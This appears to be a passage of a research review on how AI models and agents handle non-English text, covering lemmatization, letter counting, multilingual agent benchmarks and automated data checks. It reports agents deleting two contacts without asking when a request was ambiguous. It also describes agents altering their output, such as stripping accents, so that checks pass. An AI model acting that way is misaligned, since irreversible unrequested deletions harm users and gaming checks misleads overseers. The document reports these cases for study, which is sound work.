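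Earlier wug tests gave conflicting results, as Pantelidou and colleagues acknowledge. In a 2023 study by Weissweiler and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 did better in German than in English, even though German plurals are more complex and more of the training text is in English. A 2024 study by Dang and colleagues covered six languages and found that a language's complexity, particularly how predictable its word forms are, was a good predictor of performance.

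Newer work mostly supports the explanation from data. *Evaluating Metalinguistic Knowledge in Large Language Models across the World's Languages* (2026) tested three models on the grammar of more than 2,600 languages. Accuracy was low overall and strongly correlated with the resources available for each language. This is much broader evidence, but knowing facts about a language's grammar is a different skill from handling its words. *Creating ConLangs to Probe the Metalinguistic Grammatical Knowledge of LLMs* (2025) used invented languages defined by sets of grammatical features. Some strong models lemmatized the heavily inflected languages better than those with little inflection, in which they left some nouns and verbs inflected. Heavy inflection therefore does not always make lemmatization harder for a model.

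If training data is the main cause, a current model should lemmatize Finnish better than Xhosa, even though both languages are highly inflected. None of these studies compares the two.

### Counting by reading

Small models are bad at counting by reading, which means giving a number without running any code. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested small open models on how often a letter occurs in a word, and they did little better than random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. The Gemma and Qwen models mostly gave the same answer, usually 1, whatever the word.

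Larger models do much better on short English words. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The larger models usually scored above 90% on four simple tasks, including counting the characters in a word and checking whether it contains a given letter.

The remaining errors were concentrated in words that are split into many tokens. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models counted the characters correctly in 97.7% of English words that took one token, but in only 46.2% of words that took six or more. Reasoning raised the second figure to 75%. Words with many tokens also tend to be long, which could explain some of the drop. To separate the effects of length and tokenization, Larni and colleagues compared English words with random strings of the same lengths, which split into shorter tokens (about 1.9 letters each, against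 3.2 in English). Only 25 of 197 comparisons across all tasks showed a significant difference, but the random strings were easier in 23 of those, which suggests that tokenization has some effect.

*CharBench* (2025), also in English, found that tokens mattered less than how many times the letter occurred. The two results are compatible because counting all the characters in a word is a different task from counting one letter.

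Knowing a word can also interfere with counting its letters. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025 leading models correctly counted the r's in "strawberry", a question models had been known for getting wrong. But adding an extra r to the word, along with a distracting parenthesis, made Google's Gemini miscount. These are a few hand-picked examples, and later models may handle them. The same kind of error could affect an agent asked to find misspelled names, since the correct spelling may influence its answer.

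Finding text by its position is far harder. When Larni and colleagues asked models for the characters between two numbered positions in a document of a few hundred words, a task that takes one line of code, the best model was right 6.75% of the time.

### Counting in other scripts

Models can do better in low-resource languages when the task concerns letters rather than meanings. In *EXECUTE*, Edman, Schmid and Fraser (2025) gave models twelve tasks, such as deleting every instance of a letter from a word or swapping two letters. Deleting every instance of a letter requires finding them all, as does counting, which was not among the tasks. The table shows results for Llama 3.3, including a version of English in which the researchers replaced each Latin letter with an Amharic character.

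| Task | English | English in Amharic characters | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the word contain this letter? | 75.7% | 98.6% | 91.8% |
| Delete every instance of a letter | 67.5% | 98.9% | 97.6% |
| Swap two letters | 12.7% | 98.3% | 93.7% |
| Average of all twelve tasks | 75.2% | 98.0% | 96.4% |

The middle column is the most informative, because only the script has changed. In ordinary English, a token covers about three letters, and the model tends to produce real words even when the answer should be a meaningless string. In the disguised version, each character takes one or more tokens of its own and the model doesn't recognize the words, so neither problem arises. Smaller tokens alone don't explain the improvement. When Edman and colleagues fed the model ordinary English one byte at a time, its average fell to 39.4%, partly because such input is so unusual that the model often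 produced nonsense.

English did not score consistently above or below the other languages. All seven models in the main comparison scored higher in Chinese than in English, and all seven scored lower in Russian. In Hindi, Llama 3.3 averaged 56.4%, but Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters averaged 86.2%, higher than its score in English. A test of one model is therefore weak evidence of how well language models in general handle a language.

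Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TASE*, report the opposite order for Chinese. They tested more than 20 models on ten kinds of task in English, Chinese and Korean. OpenAI's o3 scored 86.7% in English, 69.1% in Chinese and 67.8% in Korean, and GPT-4.1 scored 39.9%, 27.9% and 25.8%. (The paper also gives o3 an overall average of 65.6%, below all three of its language scores, so the two calculations must weight the tasks differently.)

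These scores cover counting and other tasks, including riddles, recognizing characters drawn in dots, and splitting Chinese characters into components. Zhao and colleagues found that the best models, including o3, came close to human accuracy when counting how often an item occurs in a text. Splitting characters is a more likely source of the gap. In tests by Edman and colleagues, no model could list the components of more than 16.4% of Chinese characters. An agent rarely needs to list components when cleaning a customer file in Chinese.

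### Frequency lists by reading

*One ruler to measure them all* (Kim, Russell and colleagues, 2025), which covers 26 languages, includes the closest test to a realistic counting job. The model reads a long list of words and must name the ten most common. In the easy version, those ten appear 30 times each and all the others 3 times. Models averaged 36.4% in English. In the hard version, with counts of 20 and 10, no model reached 1% in any language. On shorter lists, models did worse in the low-resource languages (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil) than in the others. The gap narrowed on the longest lists because scores were poor in every language.

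The wrong answers often looked like real results. Llama 3.1 replied to an English list with "the", "and", "of" and other words that are common in English generally. In Japanese, o3-mini gave ten words and added a note that described them as the result of a mechanical frequency analysis but also called the analysis "a hypothetical analysis example". Someone who can't read Japanese, or who copies only the ten words into a report, would miss that warning.

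The models are from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. The test also repeats each word in a single form, so it requires no lemmatization. Making a frequency list of real Finnish text would be harder.

### Counting with code

An agent can avoid most of these errors by writing a program. A long list doesn't cause a program to miscount, the program gives the same answer each time, and someone can inspect the script later. Scores on tests where a model counts by reading therefore don't predict well how accurately an agent counts when it runs code. Anyone who checks an agent's figures should first find out which method it used.

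Code still needs a definition of what to count. The word हिन्दी ("Hindi"), for example, has six code points, which take 18 bytes in UTF-8. Unicode also has rules for grouping code points into visible characters, called grapheme clusters. हिन्दी has three clusters under the rules in force before 2023 but two under the current rules, which count न् and दी as one unit. An agent asked for the word's length could report any of these figures in good faith.

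*grapheme-kit* (2026), a Python library, counts grapheme clusters and offers tools for several complex scripts. Its accuracy depends on another library that groups code points into clusters, so an update to that library could change the count for the same text. The splitting and search defaults described earlier cause similar problems for word counts. As with encodings, a test on unaccented English wouldn't reveal whether a program counts bytes, code points or visible characters.

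### How lemma errors distort a frequency table

Code can also count lemmas correctly when the lemmas themselves are wrong. Suppose the Finnish clinic asks which body part its notes mention most often. The agent assigns a lemma to each mention, then counts the lemmas with a script. The notes contain 200 relevant mentions, and the agent makes mistakes only with *käsi* ("hand"), whose stem changes.

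| Forms in the notes | Mentions | Correct lemma | Agent's lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| *käsi* | 30 | *käsi* | *käsi* |
| *käden*, *kädessä* | 35 | *käsi* | *käde* |
| *käteen*, *kättä* | 25 | *käsi* | *käte* |
| Forms of *selkä* ("back") | 60 | *selkä* | *selkä* |
| Forms of *polvi* ("knee") | 50 | *polvi* | *polvi* |

Neither *käde* nor *käte* is a Finnish word. They split the mentions of hands over three rows, and the ranking changes:

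| Rank | Correct table | Agent's table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | *käsi*, 90 | *selkä*, 60 |
| 2 | *selkä*, 60 | *polvi*, 50 |
| 3 | *polvi*, 50 | *käde*, 35 |
| 4 | | *käsi*, 30 |
| 5 | | *käte*, 25 |
| Total | 200 | 200 |

The hand drops from first place to fourth. Each mention still has exactly one lemma, so the total is right and a check that adds up the column would pass. If the clinic's report shows only the top two rows, both are real words with correct counts, and there is no sign that anything is missing.

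The agent lemmatized 140 of the 200 mentions correctly, or 70%. If the 60 errors had been spread so that each of the three words lost 30% of its mentions, the counts would have been 63, 42 and 35, and the ranking would have stayed the same. Whether a ranking is right therefore depends both on the lemmatizer's accuracy and on whether its errors fall on the same word, which is likely when a word's stem changes in a way the model handles badly. English nouns are less affected, because a model that makes the same mistake every time can split "hand" and "hands" over two rows at most.

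Inconsistent errors can put even a single word form under more than one lemma. Braga and colleagues asked models to do a related task, reducing words to their stems, and noticed that the same word sometimes got different stems in different documents. They had used a setting that makes a model's output partly random, which may have contributed. An agent that lemmatizes a large file in batches could similarly put *kädessä* under *käsi* in one batch and under *käde* in the next.

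A false lemma can also be a real word. *Haavan* can mean "of the wound", from *haava*, or "of the aspen", from *haapa*. If the agent chooses *haapa*, the clinic's count of wounds is too low and the table wrongly includes aspens. The agent can make such errors easier to find by listing the forms it counted beside each lemma. Someone who reads Finnish would then see *käden* and *kädessä* beside *käde* and know that they should be counted under *käsi*.

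## Agent benchmarks across languages

Tests of lemmatization and counting each measure one skill, while an agent benchmark checks whether an agent completes a whole job, such as finding emails, booking a meeting and reporting back. Several research groups have translated such benchmarks from English into other languages, and nearly every agent they tested did worse on the translated versions. These results are good evidence that agents fail more often in other languages, but weaker evidence about silent corruption, because users would notice many of these failures immediately and some did no harm.

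### Changing only the language

GAIA2, an English benchmark from Meta, gives an agent a simulated phone with apps such as email and a calendar. Each task includes a fictional phone owner, that person's data and a request. A verifier compares the agent's changes with a list of correct ones, and a language model judges free text such as the final reply.

In *OMNILINGUALGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated 640 of these tasks into Spanish, Portuguese, French, Italian, German, Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese. They translated the requests and the text in the apps and in the list of correct actions, but left identifiers and times unchanged. The Turkish phone therefore holds the same contacts and meetings as the English one, and the same actions are correct, so if the agent does worse in Turkish, the language should be the reason.

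This reasoning fails if the translation breaks the task, which happens easily because the parts of a benchmark refer to one another. In one Chinese task, the agent had to find condominiums, but the translated data labelled them sometimes as 公寓 ("apartment") and sometimes as 共管公寓 ("condominium"), so no filter could pick out the right properties. To limit such mismatches, Caciolai and colleagues had the translating model reuse a table of recurring names and terms. Kuang, Fan and colleagues (2026) used a similar method for *BABELARENA*, an Alibaba benchmark, after finding that translating each text separately broke references in 8 of 40 trial tasks.

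Even a consistent translation can change what a task asks for. One English request referred to "events whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, so the agent filtered by people's jobs, found nothing and failed all nine runs. The Indonesian version had the same error, but the agent guessed the intended meaning and passed every time.

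Caciolai and colleagues also measured how translation quality affects scores. They had a weaker model retranslate the same tasks and ran two agents on both versions. Both agents scored about 4 points lower on the weaker translation (from 31.2% to 27.2%, and from 32.7% to 28.9%). A poor translation alone can therefore create a gap of several points.

Simulated customers can also create false gaps between languages, since an agent may fail when its customer asks for the wrong thing. In *SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays a customer who asks the agent for help. The simulated customer made serious errors in 21% of the English runs and in 23–31% of the fully translated ones.

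### Seven agents and ten languages

Every agent that Caciolai and colleagues tested did worse outside English. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three runs passed.

| Agent | English | Average of ten other languages | Gap in points | Share of English score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% | 9.1 | 11% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4% | 58.5% | 9.9 | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2% | 53.4% | 8.8 | 14% |
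| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5% | 54.2% | 12.3 | 18% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.3% | 51.4% | 11.9 | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 62.2% | 50.2% | 12.0 | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B | 56.6% | 38.2% | 18.4 | 33% |

Gemini had the smallest gap in points between English and the other languages, partly because it solved fewer tasks in English to begin with. Claude had the smallest gap as a share of its English score.

People usually run an agent once per job, so these scores overstate the performance they can expect. For a single run, Claude's gap was 14.0 points instead of 9.1. Claude could still solve most tasks in other languages, but less reliably.

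Across the seven agents, the losses were largest in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi. The pattern is less clear for individual models. Claude's scores on the four kinds of task average 71.4% in Chinese, German and Italian, and 74.9% in Turkish, the most heavily inflected of the ten languages. Rich inflection therefore did not stand out as an obstacle in these tasks. But the tasks mostly involve finding and changing records in apps, which needs little of the lemmatization that made the Finnish clinic's count hard.

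### How much of the gap is the agent's fault

Caciolai and colleagues estimate that agent errors account for 55% of the gap, translation defects for 35% and verifier errors for 10%. The estimate covers only Claude Opus 4.7.

To get these figures, they had a language model compare failed runs with successful English runs of the same task. It classified a failure as a translation error if the translated text had changed what the agent should do, and as a verifier error if the agent had acted correctly but still failed. In one Spanish run, for example, the judging model rejected an email for misspelling "Dupont" as "Dupon", although the agent had spelled the name correctly. The remaining failures were counted as the agent's own.

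The choice of failures to examine made a large difference, because a translation error that breaks a task causes every run to fail, while an agent's mistake may cause only one of three runs to fail.

| Failed runs from tasks that the agent | Translation | Verifier | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| never solved in the other language | 59% | 8% | 33% |
| sometimes solved in the other language | 12% | 13% | 75% |

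Caciolai and colleagues sampled two groups of cases and weighted each by its true number of failed runs. One group contained the most striking cases, which the agent always solved in English and never in the other language. A researcher who examined only that group would mostly have blamed the translation. If the paper's weighted shares apply to Claude's single-run gap, the agent itself accounts for a little under 8 of the 14 points.

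Human reviewers agreed with 128 of the 140 model verdicts they checked, but they saw each verdict before giving their own opinion, which may have made them more likely to agree. The agent's share of the gap ranges from 40% in Italian to 77% in Turkish, and in Hindi translation may account for nearly half of the gap. These figures for individual languages are much less certain because each is based on only about 15 tasks.

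The paper also estimates how many of the translated tasks are impossible. It takes 6,056 pairs, each consisting of an English task and one translation, and sets aside every pair in which the agent solved the translated version at least once. That leaves three groups, according to whether the agent always, sometimes or never solved the English version. Multiplying the size of each group by its rate of translation defects gives

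(435 × 0.59 + 382 × 0.16 + 728 × 0.10) / 6,056 ≈ 6.4%

The share of tasks with some harmful translation defect is probably higher than 6.4%. Caciolai and colleagues treat the pairs they set aside as free of translation defects, but a bad translation can make a task harder without making it impossible. They attribute to translation 12% of the failures in tasks that agents sometimes solved.

### One contact or two

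In the study's most worrying case, the request was "Delete my contact from the US" on a phone with two American contacts. In English, "my contact" refers to one person, so Claude noticed the conflict and asked which one to delete in all three runs.

Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian have no articles and do not have to mark the plural, so the translated phrase could mean one contact or several. In all nine runs in these languages, Claude deleted both contacts without asking. One of the three Spanish runs also failed, because the agent found only one of the two contacts and so had no reason to ask.

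The paper's table of cases codes the deletions as a translation defect, while its introduction lists the same mechanism as an agent failure. Coding them as a defect makes sense for scoring, because the translated request no longer contains the clue that made the English answer correct. But a Chinese speaker might well phrase the request this way, so an overseer should not dismiss the case as a flaw in the test. Whatever the language, an agent that finds two matches should ask which one the user means before making a deletion it can't undo. Some of the 35% attributed to translation may therefore be a real risk to users.

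### Little sign of worse counting

If agents handle numbers worse in languages other than English, more of their runs should fail the verifier's checks on quantities, such as the number of emails retrieved. Caciolai and colleagues sorted three agents' failed runs by the first check each run failed. The table shows how much each type of failure rose or fell outside English, in percentage points.

| First check failed | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi 2.6 |
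|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities | +0.04 | −0.33 | +0.06 |
| Categories, such as who attends a meeting | +0.08 | +0.05 | −0.12 |
| Number of actions | +10.6 | +5.3 | +5.7 |
| Wording of messages and replies | +6.2 | +3.4 | +3.5 |
| All failures | +17.0 | +9.3 | +11.1 |

Failures on quantities hardly changed. Nearly all of the increase in failures came from agents that made the wrong number of changes or wrote unsatisfactory messages. This is fairly strong evidence that agents don't have a general weakness with numbers outside English.

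The table is weaker evidence against the kind of wrong count that matters to the Finnish clinic. An agent that misses some records in a search will also update too few of them, and the table would list that run as an error in the number of actions. If the agent states a wrong total in its reply, the run may appear as a wording error. Because the table records only the first failed check, a run with the wrong number of changes could also contain a wrong quantity that the table doesn't show. The tasks also weren't designed to test whether agents can count inflected words in running text.

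Some of the extra actions did no damage. In one Indonesian run, the agent was asked to save 13 apartments and saved one of them twice, which left the list correct. Other agents made a mistake, noticed it and corrected it. The verifier failed these runs because it compares the number of changes, not whether the final data are right. The 10.6-point increase for Claude therefore overstates the damage.

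Outside English, all three agents also used more of their tool calls for reading and fewer for making changes. The share used for changes fell from 32.1% to 29.9% for Claude and by similar amounts for the other two. On the tasks where it did worse than in English, Claude made 11 fewer tool calls on average, which Caciolai and colleagues interpret as giving up early. An agent that gives up early is more likely to leave work undone than to damage something.

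### Searches that find nothing

Some failures in non-Latin scripts come from missed matches. Caciolai and colleagues examined 939 Chinese, Hindi and Japanese tasks and found 88 script-related failures. Most often, the agent searched for a name in one script when the tool required it in another. In many of these cases, the agent had noticed both forms in its reasoning but still tried only one. In 53 of the 88, the data mixed scripts, as real customer files often do. They estimate that these lapses lower scores by about 2 points, roughly half the gap between these languages and ones such as Spanish or Indonesian.

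Kuang and colleagues found the same problem on a larger scale in shopping tasks. The shop's search tool ranks products by the words they share with the query, so a query in the wrong language or wording may return nothing. In eight low-resource languages, 54–69% of product searches returned no results, depending on the model, compared with 6–17% in English. Claude Opus 4.8 made about 19 searches per task in these languages, up from 5 in English.

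The agents often recovered, but only after extra work. In one Telugu task, Qwen 3.8 Max started with English search phrases and made 158 searches, 126 of which found nothing. It ended up with the same four products as in English, which had taken five searches.

An agent that gets an empty result at least has a sign that something is wrong, but a partial result, like the Finnish clinic's, gives no such sign. These experiments show that mismatched wording is common and that agents can work around it when a search fails completely, but not whether agents notice when a search returns only some of the right records.

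### Success in 23 languages

Kuang and colleagues built a benchmark with 699 tasks in each of 23 languages. The tasks include ordering food, planning trips and answering customers' questions. Five models did worse in languages with less digital text. The table gives the average success rate for a single run.

| Model | High-resource (7 languages) | Medium-resource (8) | Low-resource (8) | Difference, high to low |
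|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.3% | 48.1% | 44.8% | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 51.2% | 48.0% | 44.7% | 6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.9% | 42.4% | 36.4% | 9.5 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 45.8% | 42.9% | 40.1% | 5.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 43.9% | 36.8% | 8.5 |

The high-resource group includes English, Chinese, Japanese, French, Russian, Arabic and Spanish, so its differences from the low-resource group don't measure the gap between English and other languages. They also don't separate the effect of resources from that of script, because all eight low-resource languages, including Burmese, Tamil and Belarusian, use non-Latin scripts.

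Kuang and colleagues had a model label the main cause of each of 1,600 agent failures, 400 each in English, Chinese, Thai and Tamil. Wrong or incomplete results were the largest category in all four languages. English and Chinese had a similar mix of causes. In Thai and Tamil, a larger share of the failures came from misused tools and from agents that got stuck, often repeating the same steps. Because the sample has the same number of failures in each language, it can be used to compare the mix of causes but not how often each kind of failure occurs.

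Only 3–5% of each model's failures had a label that explicitly named language as the cause. Most of these involved tool misuse, such as entering a value in the wrong language. The true share of failures caused by language could be higher, because each failure had one main label, which usually described what went wrong rather than why. For example, if an agent got stuck in Tamil because its searches used the wrong words, the failure could be labeled "looping".

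The language category included garbled characters, so these were the main cause of at most 5% of any model's failures in the sample. Kuang and colleagues give no separate figure for them. A garbled name would not be counted as a failure if the agent still finished its task.

On one set of tasks, agents working in low-resource languages also used 1.7 to 2.1 times as many input tokens as in English, over about the same number of turns. The extra tokens can cause failures. When Caciolai and colleagues gave open models a limit of 131,000 tokens, up to 44% of Hindi runs, 34% of Japanese runs and 20% of Chinese runs hit it. They raised the limit and rescored the runs that had failed only because of it. An ordinary user might see only that the agent had lost track of its work.

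### The request, the tools or the data

A Thai speaker may use an agent to work on data in English or Thai. Nguyen and colleagues tested how much the language of the data matters by translating customer-service tasks in stages into Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino and Chinese.

| What is not in English | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% |
| The conversation | 61% |
| The descriptions of the tools | 55% |
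| The conversation, tool descriptions, company rules and database | 51% |

The third row covers two agents and the others cover three, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The average barely fell when only the language of the conversation changed, but it fell 11 points when everything was translated. With everything translated, Thai had the lowest average (45%) and Chinese the highest (58%).

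Translation errors may explain part of this drop, because Nguyen and colleagues ran the experiment before making 2,894 corrections to the translated material. But native speakers who reviewed 1,004 of the texts found only four errors that could change the correct action or result.

The agents' most common mistakes in the fully translated version were skipping a required action and breaking one of the company's rules, each about six times per 100 turns. They entered a wrong value into a tool less than once per 100 turns. Checking that every tool call is well formed would therefore miss most of their mistakes.

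An experiment with coding agents also suggests that the language of the request has a small effect. MAPS, a set of agent benchmarks in ten languages other than English, translates the instructions but leaves the tools and working environment unchanged. *ToFu* (Ruan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) added a step that translates each request into English before the agent starts and translates the reply back at the end. On the coding part of MAPS, this raised Claude Opus 4.6's scores by an average of 2.5 points. Scores rose in seven languages and stayed about the same or fell slightly in the other three.

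The translation step is well suited to coding, where much of the material is already in English. But in a task like cleaning the shop's customer file, the text that the agent must preserve is in other languages, and translating it could introduce new errors. Ruan and colleagues protect code and specially marked passages from translation. An agent that cleans data would need the same protection for every cell it should not change.

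Models sometimes translate values even when there is no translation step. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (Chauhan, Butler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer who asks in Spanish to add *pan sin gluten* to an order. The model chooses the right tool but enters "gluten-free bread".

In one of Chauhan and colleagues' two test sets, Qwen2.5-14B, an older open model, chose the right tool and filled in all the required fields in 91% of cases, but all the text was in the right language in only 52%. These figures overstate the general problem because the researchers selected requests on which it could occur or already had. Training on Spanish examples raised the 52% to as much as 79%.

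A strict system would reject the English value, making the error visible. A system that accepts any text would store "gluten-free bread" among the Spanish orders, and a later search for *pan sin gluten* would miss it. This is silent corruption, even though every character is intact and the meaning is right.

### Larger and newer models

A better model can still have a larger gap between its scores in English and in other languages. Caciolai and colleagues compared four sizes of Qwen 3.5 and found that the gap grew from 8.1 points in the smallest model to 12.7 in the largest. The largest model also scored much higher overall, so the gap shrank slightly as a share of the English score, from about 45% to 40%.

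More reasoning helped only a little. When Caciolai and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 in Italian, Japanese and Turkish, moving from one high reasoning setting to a higher one reduced the average gap from 9.2 to 7.8 points.

Monjur, Nisar and colleagues (2026) built six websites for *LOWAGENT*, including a shop and a railway booking service, in English, Bengali, Hindi, Urdu and Amharic. Their tests include GPT-6 Luna, the most recent model in these studies. The table shows the success rate on 450 tasks in English and the change in percentage points in each other language.

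| Model | English | Bengali | Hindi | Urdu | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.4% | −3.7 | −1.5 | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.3% | −7.3 | −6.6 | −9.3 | −16.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.6% | −11.2 | −8.9 | −15.6 | −14.7 |

GPT-6 Luna had a larger gap than its predecessor in three of the four languages. Monjur and colleagues ran every model at its lowest reasoning setting, so GPT-6 Luna may do better in normal use. Some small open models did far worse. Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40.9% in English and 34.5 points lower in Amharic.

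One failure would have been easy to overlook. In a Bengali shopping task, an agent found the right kind of product but skipped the price filter and chose an item over the price limit. On the same task in English, it applied the filter and chose correctly.

### Failures a user would not notice

Benchmarks record all of these cases as failures, but they would look very different to the person who gave the agent the job.

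| Failed run | What the user would probably notice |
|---|---|
| Chinese: the agent deletes two contacts instead of asking which one | Nothing, until they need the second contact |
| Spanish: the agent mentions saving some apartments in its reasoning but never does it | Nothing, until they open the list |
| Japanese: the agent looks for job titles instead of event titles | A plausible answer that no events match |
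| Bengali: the agent chooses an item outside the price limit | The wrong price, if they check it |
| Tamil: the agent repeats the same steps without progress | That the job never finishes |
| Indonesian: the agent saves one of 13 apartments twice | Nothing, because the list is correct |

Only the first failure is clearly silent corruption, since it destroys data the user wanted to keep. The next three could easily be mistaken for success, but they leave the existing data intact. The Tamil failure is obvious, and the Indonesian one did no harm.

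None of these multilingual studies reports what share of failures would have looked like success to the user. As a rough illustration, if 45% of failures looked like success in every language, as in Advani's English airline tasks, the averages from Nguyen and colleagues would imply about 17 false successes per 100 tasks in English and 22 in the fully translated version.

The share of failures that look like success may well depend on the language. Agents failed 55% of the fully translated Thai tasks. If only 30% of those failures looked like success, perhaps because more of the agents got stuck, there would be about 16 or 17 false successes per 100 tasks, no more than in English. If the share were 60%, there would be 33. A higher failure rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that users face more hidden errors.

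To measure the share, researchers could show each failed run's final message to a speaker of the language and ask whether the job appears to be done. They would also need to compare all the data before and after the run, since the message can look fine even when the run has damaged an unrelated record. Monjur and colleagues already check for unintended changes in some of their tasks.

Benchmarks can also pass a run that contains silent errors. When an agent must report information, Monjur and colleagues normalize its answer and remove hidden characters before comparing it with the correct one. This is sensible for grading, but the same invisible differences would do harm if the agent wrote them into a customer file.

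## What automated checks catch and miss

An automated check is a fixed program that accepts or rejects an agent's output. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time. The shop owner could use such checks to confirm that the cleaned customer file is valid UTF-8, count its rows, and compare it with a schema, which lists the columns a file must have and the type of value each may hold. The owner could also run unit tests on the agent's script, or compare the names byte by byte with the original.

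The table shows which errors each check would catch, based on how the checks work rather than on measured detection rates. The entries apply when the English examples contain only unaccented letters and the byte comparison covers only text the agent should have left unchanged.

| Error | UTF-8 validation | Schema and row count | Unit tests with English examples | Byte comparison with the original | Tests with examples in the target language |
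|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid bytes | Catches | Sometimes | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Valid mojibake | Misses | Misses | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Deleted characters | Misses | Only if a required cell ends up empty | Misses | Catches | Catches |
| Mixed normalization | Misses | Misses | Misses | Only if the agent introduced it | Only if the examples include both spellings |
| Wrong lemma | Misses | Only if the schema lists the allowed lemmas | Misses | Nothing to compare | Catches for the words tested |
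| Missed inflected forms | Misses | Misses | Seldom | Misses | Catches if the examples are inflected |

### Why damaged text can pass

UTF-8 validation tests only whether the bytes follow the encoding's pattern. It rejects most files that contain Chinese in GBK or accented letters in Windows-1252. But it misses "José" corrupted to "JosÃ©" and saved as UTF-8, because Ã and © are then correctly encoded characters. It misses "Jose", "Jos" and "Jos�" for the same reason.

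A more specific check for mojibake tries to reverse it by encoding each word as Windows-1252 and reading the result as UTF-8. For a correct "José" this fails, because valid UTF-8 can't end in the byte E9. For "JosÃ©" it succeeds and gives "José", which is strong evidence of damage. But whoever writes the script has to guess which encoding caused the damage, and garbled Russian would often need Windows-1251 instead.

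A schema check catches invalid bytes only as a side effect. The program has to decode the file before it can check the columns, and only strict decoding stops at an invalid byte.

A check for empty fields catches deleted characters only when the whole field is lost. If an agent's script drops everything outside ASCII, every Russian name becomes an empty cell, and a rule that names must not be empty rejects the file. A Spanish file passes the same rule, even though "José Núñez" has become "Jos Nez".

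Byte comparison is the strongest of these checks against damaged characters, and the validator in Metzger's experiment worked in a similar way. But the comparison has to use the raw bytes. If the original is in Windows-1252 and both the agent's script and the checking script read it as UTF-8 with `errors="ignore"`, the checking script gets "Jos Nez" from the original, finds the same text in the cleaned file and reports a match.

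Comparing raw bytes also produces false alarms when the job includes a legitimate change of encoding. Converting a file to UTF-8 leaves the bytes of unaccented English unchanged, but changes those of every é in a Spanish file and every Cyrillic letter in a Russian one. An owner who gets thousands of false alarms may well switch the check off. When the encoding is meant to change, it is better to decode each file strictly, under its own encoding, and compare the characters.

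Lemmas have no original to compare with. A schema that lists the allowed lemmas would reject the false lemma *käde* but accept *haapa* ("aspen") in place of *haava* ("wound"). In the clinic's count, the agent only reads the notes, so a byte comparison always passes. A search can pass English tests but fail in Turkish, as with the search for the start of a word in the estate agent's notes.

### Rules that assume English

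UTF-8 validation, row counts and byte comparison apply the same rule to text in any language. Many other checks rely on assumptions that hold for English but fail in other languages.

| Rule | Assumption | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A name may contain only the letters A to Z, spaces and hyphens | Every name uses the English alphabet | Rejects "José" and accepts the damaged "Jose" |
| A field may hold at most 20 bytes | One letter takes one byte | Has room for 20 English letters but only six Hindi characters |
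| A line of prose must end in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark | Every script uses these marks | Rejects ordinary Hindi, which often ends sentences with । |
| The reply must contain a given word | The word has one form | Rejects a correct Finnish reply that inflects the word |

The rule about names does the most harm because agents often revise their work until the checks pass, and the easiest way to pass this one is to remove the accents. Rules about word forms also cause trouble in practice. Kuang and colleagues warn that output parsers designed for English may fail in languages with different word forms or word order.

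### Examples in test suites

Tests with examples in the target language do best in the first table, but researchers know little about how many test suites include such examples. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) describes the amount of non-English text in code as largely unknown, partly because language detection tools work poorly on code.

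The nearest figures come from a 2026 paper by Bhuiyan, Bala Kumar and Staicu. *Write in English, Nobody Understands Your Language Here* sampled 385 changes a month that added new files to GitHub projects, and looked for non-English text in the strings (pieces of text inside a program). The share of files with non-English strings rose from 3.2% in 2015 to 9.6% in 2025. In a separate sample balanced by programming language, it reached 13.3% for Python.

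These figures don't measure how many test suites cover other languages. Bhuiyan and colleagues did not separate tests from other code, and many of the strings are probably messages to users. They also discarded text whose language the detector could not confidently identify, so a test whose only non-English text is "José Núñez" might not be counted. Still, if nine files in ten have no non-English strings, most tests probably have none either.

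Models that write tests may learn the same habit. *Less Is More*, a 2025 paper (not the word-game report of the same name), studies the training data for such models and classes non-English text in code as a type of noise, because mixed languages can make code harder for a model to interpret. Its example is a Chinese error message saying that a user name can't be empty. But the paper also notes that a model has to handle non-English characters correctly when the program processes them, and removing the examples would give it less practice.

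*All Green, Still Broken* (2026) describes a web application for several markets in which tests of single components missed code that runs only for users outside the default market. The easiest remedy its developers found was to go through each affected screen as a user in another market. This is one project, but such tests can miss market-specific code in any application. Firestone and colleagues likewise advise developers of software built on language models to test with non-ASCII characters and ill-formed UTF-8.

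Kim and colleagues test agents in the target language, with 30 coding tasks in each of ten languages. They run each agent's script on the example files and then on input the agent has not seen. One Czech task is to count each letter of the alphabet in a text without being told what the alphabet is. Czech has 42 letters, including *ch*, so a script that counts c and h separately gives wrong totals, an error that no English example would reveal.

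The best model, GPT-5.5, passed 63.1% of its runs. The top three models did worst on text handling, which includes searching documents and matching user names, with pass rates of 53–56%. Giving them the instructions in English changed the pass rate by at most 7 points in the three languages tested, so the difficulty lies mostly in the data and its rules. By design, the tasks have no direct English equivalent, so the results don't measure a gap between English and other languages. They also don't show how many of the failed scripts would have passed an English test, though it would take little work to run those scripts on English input and find out.

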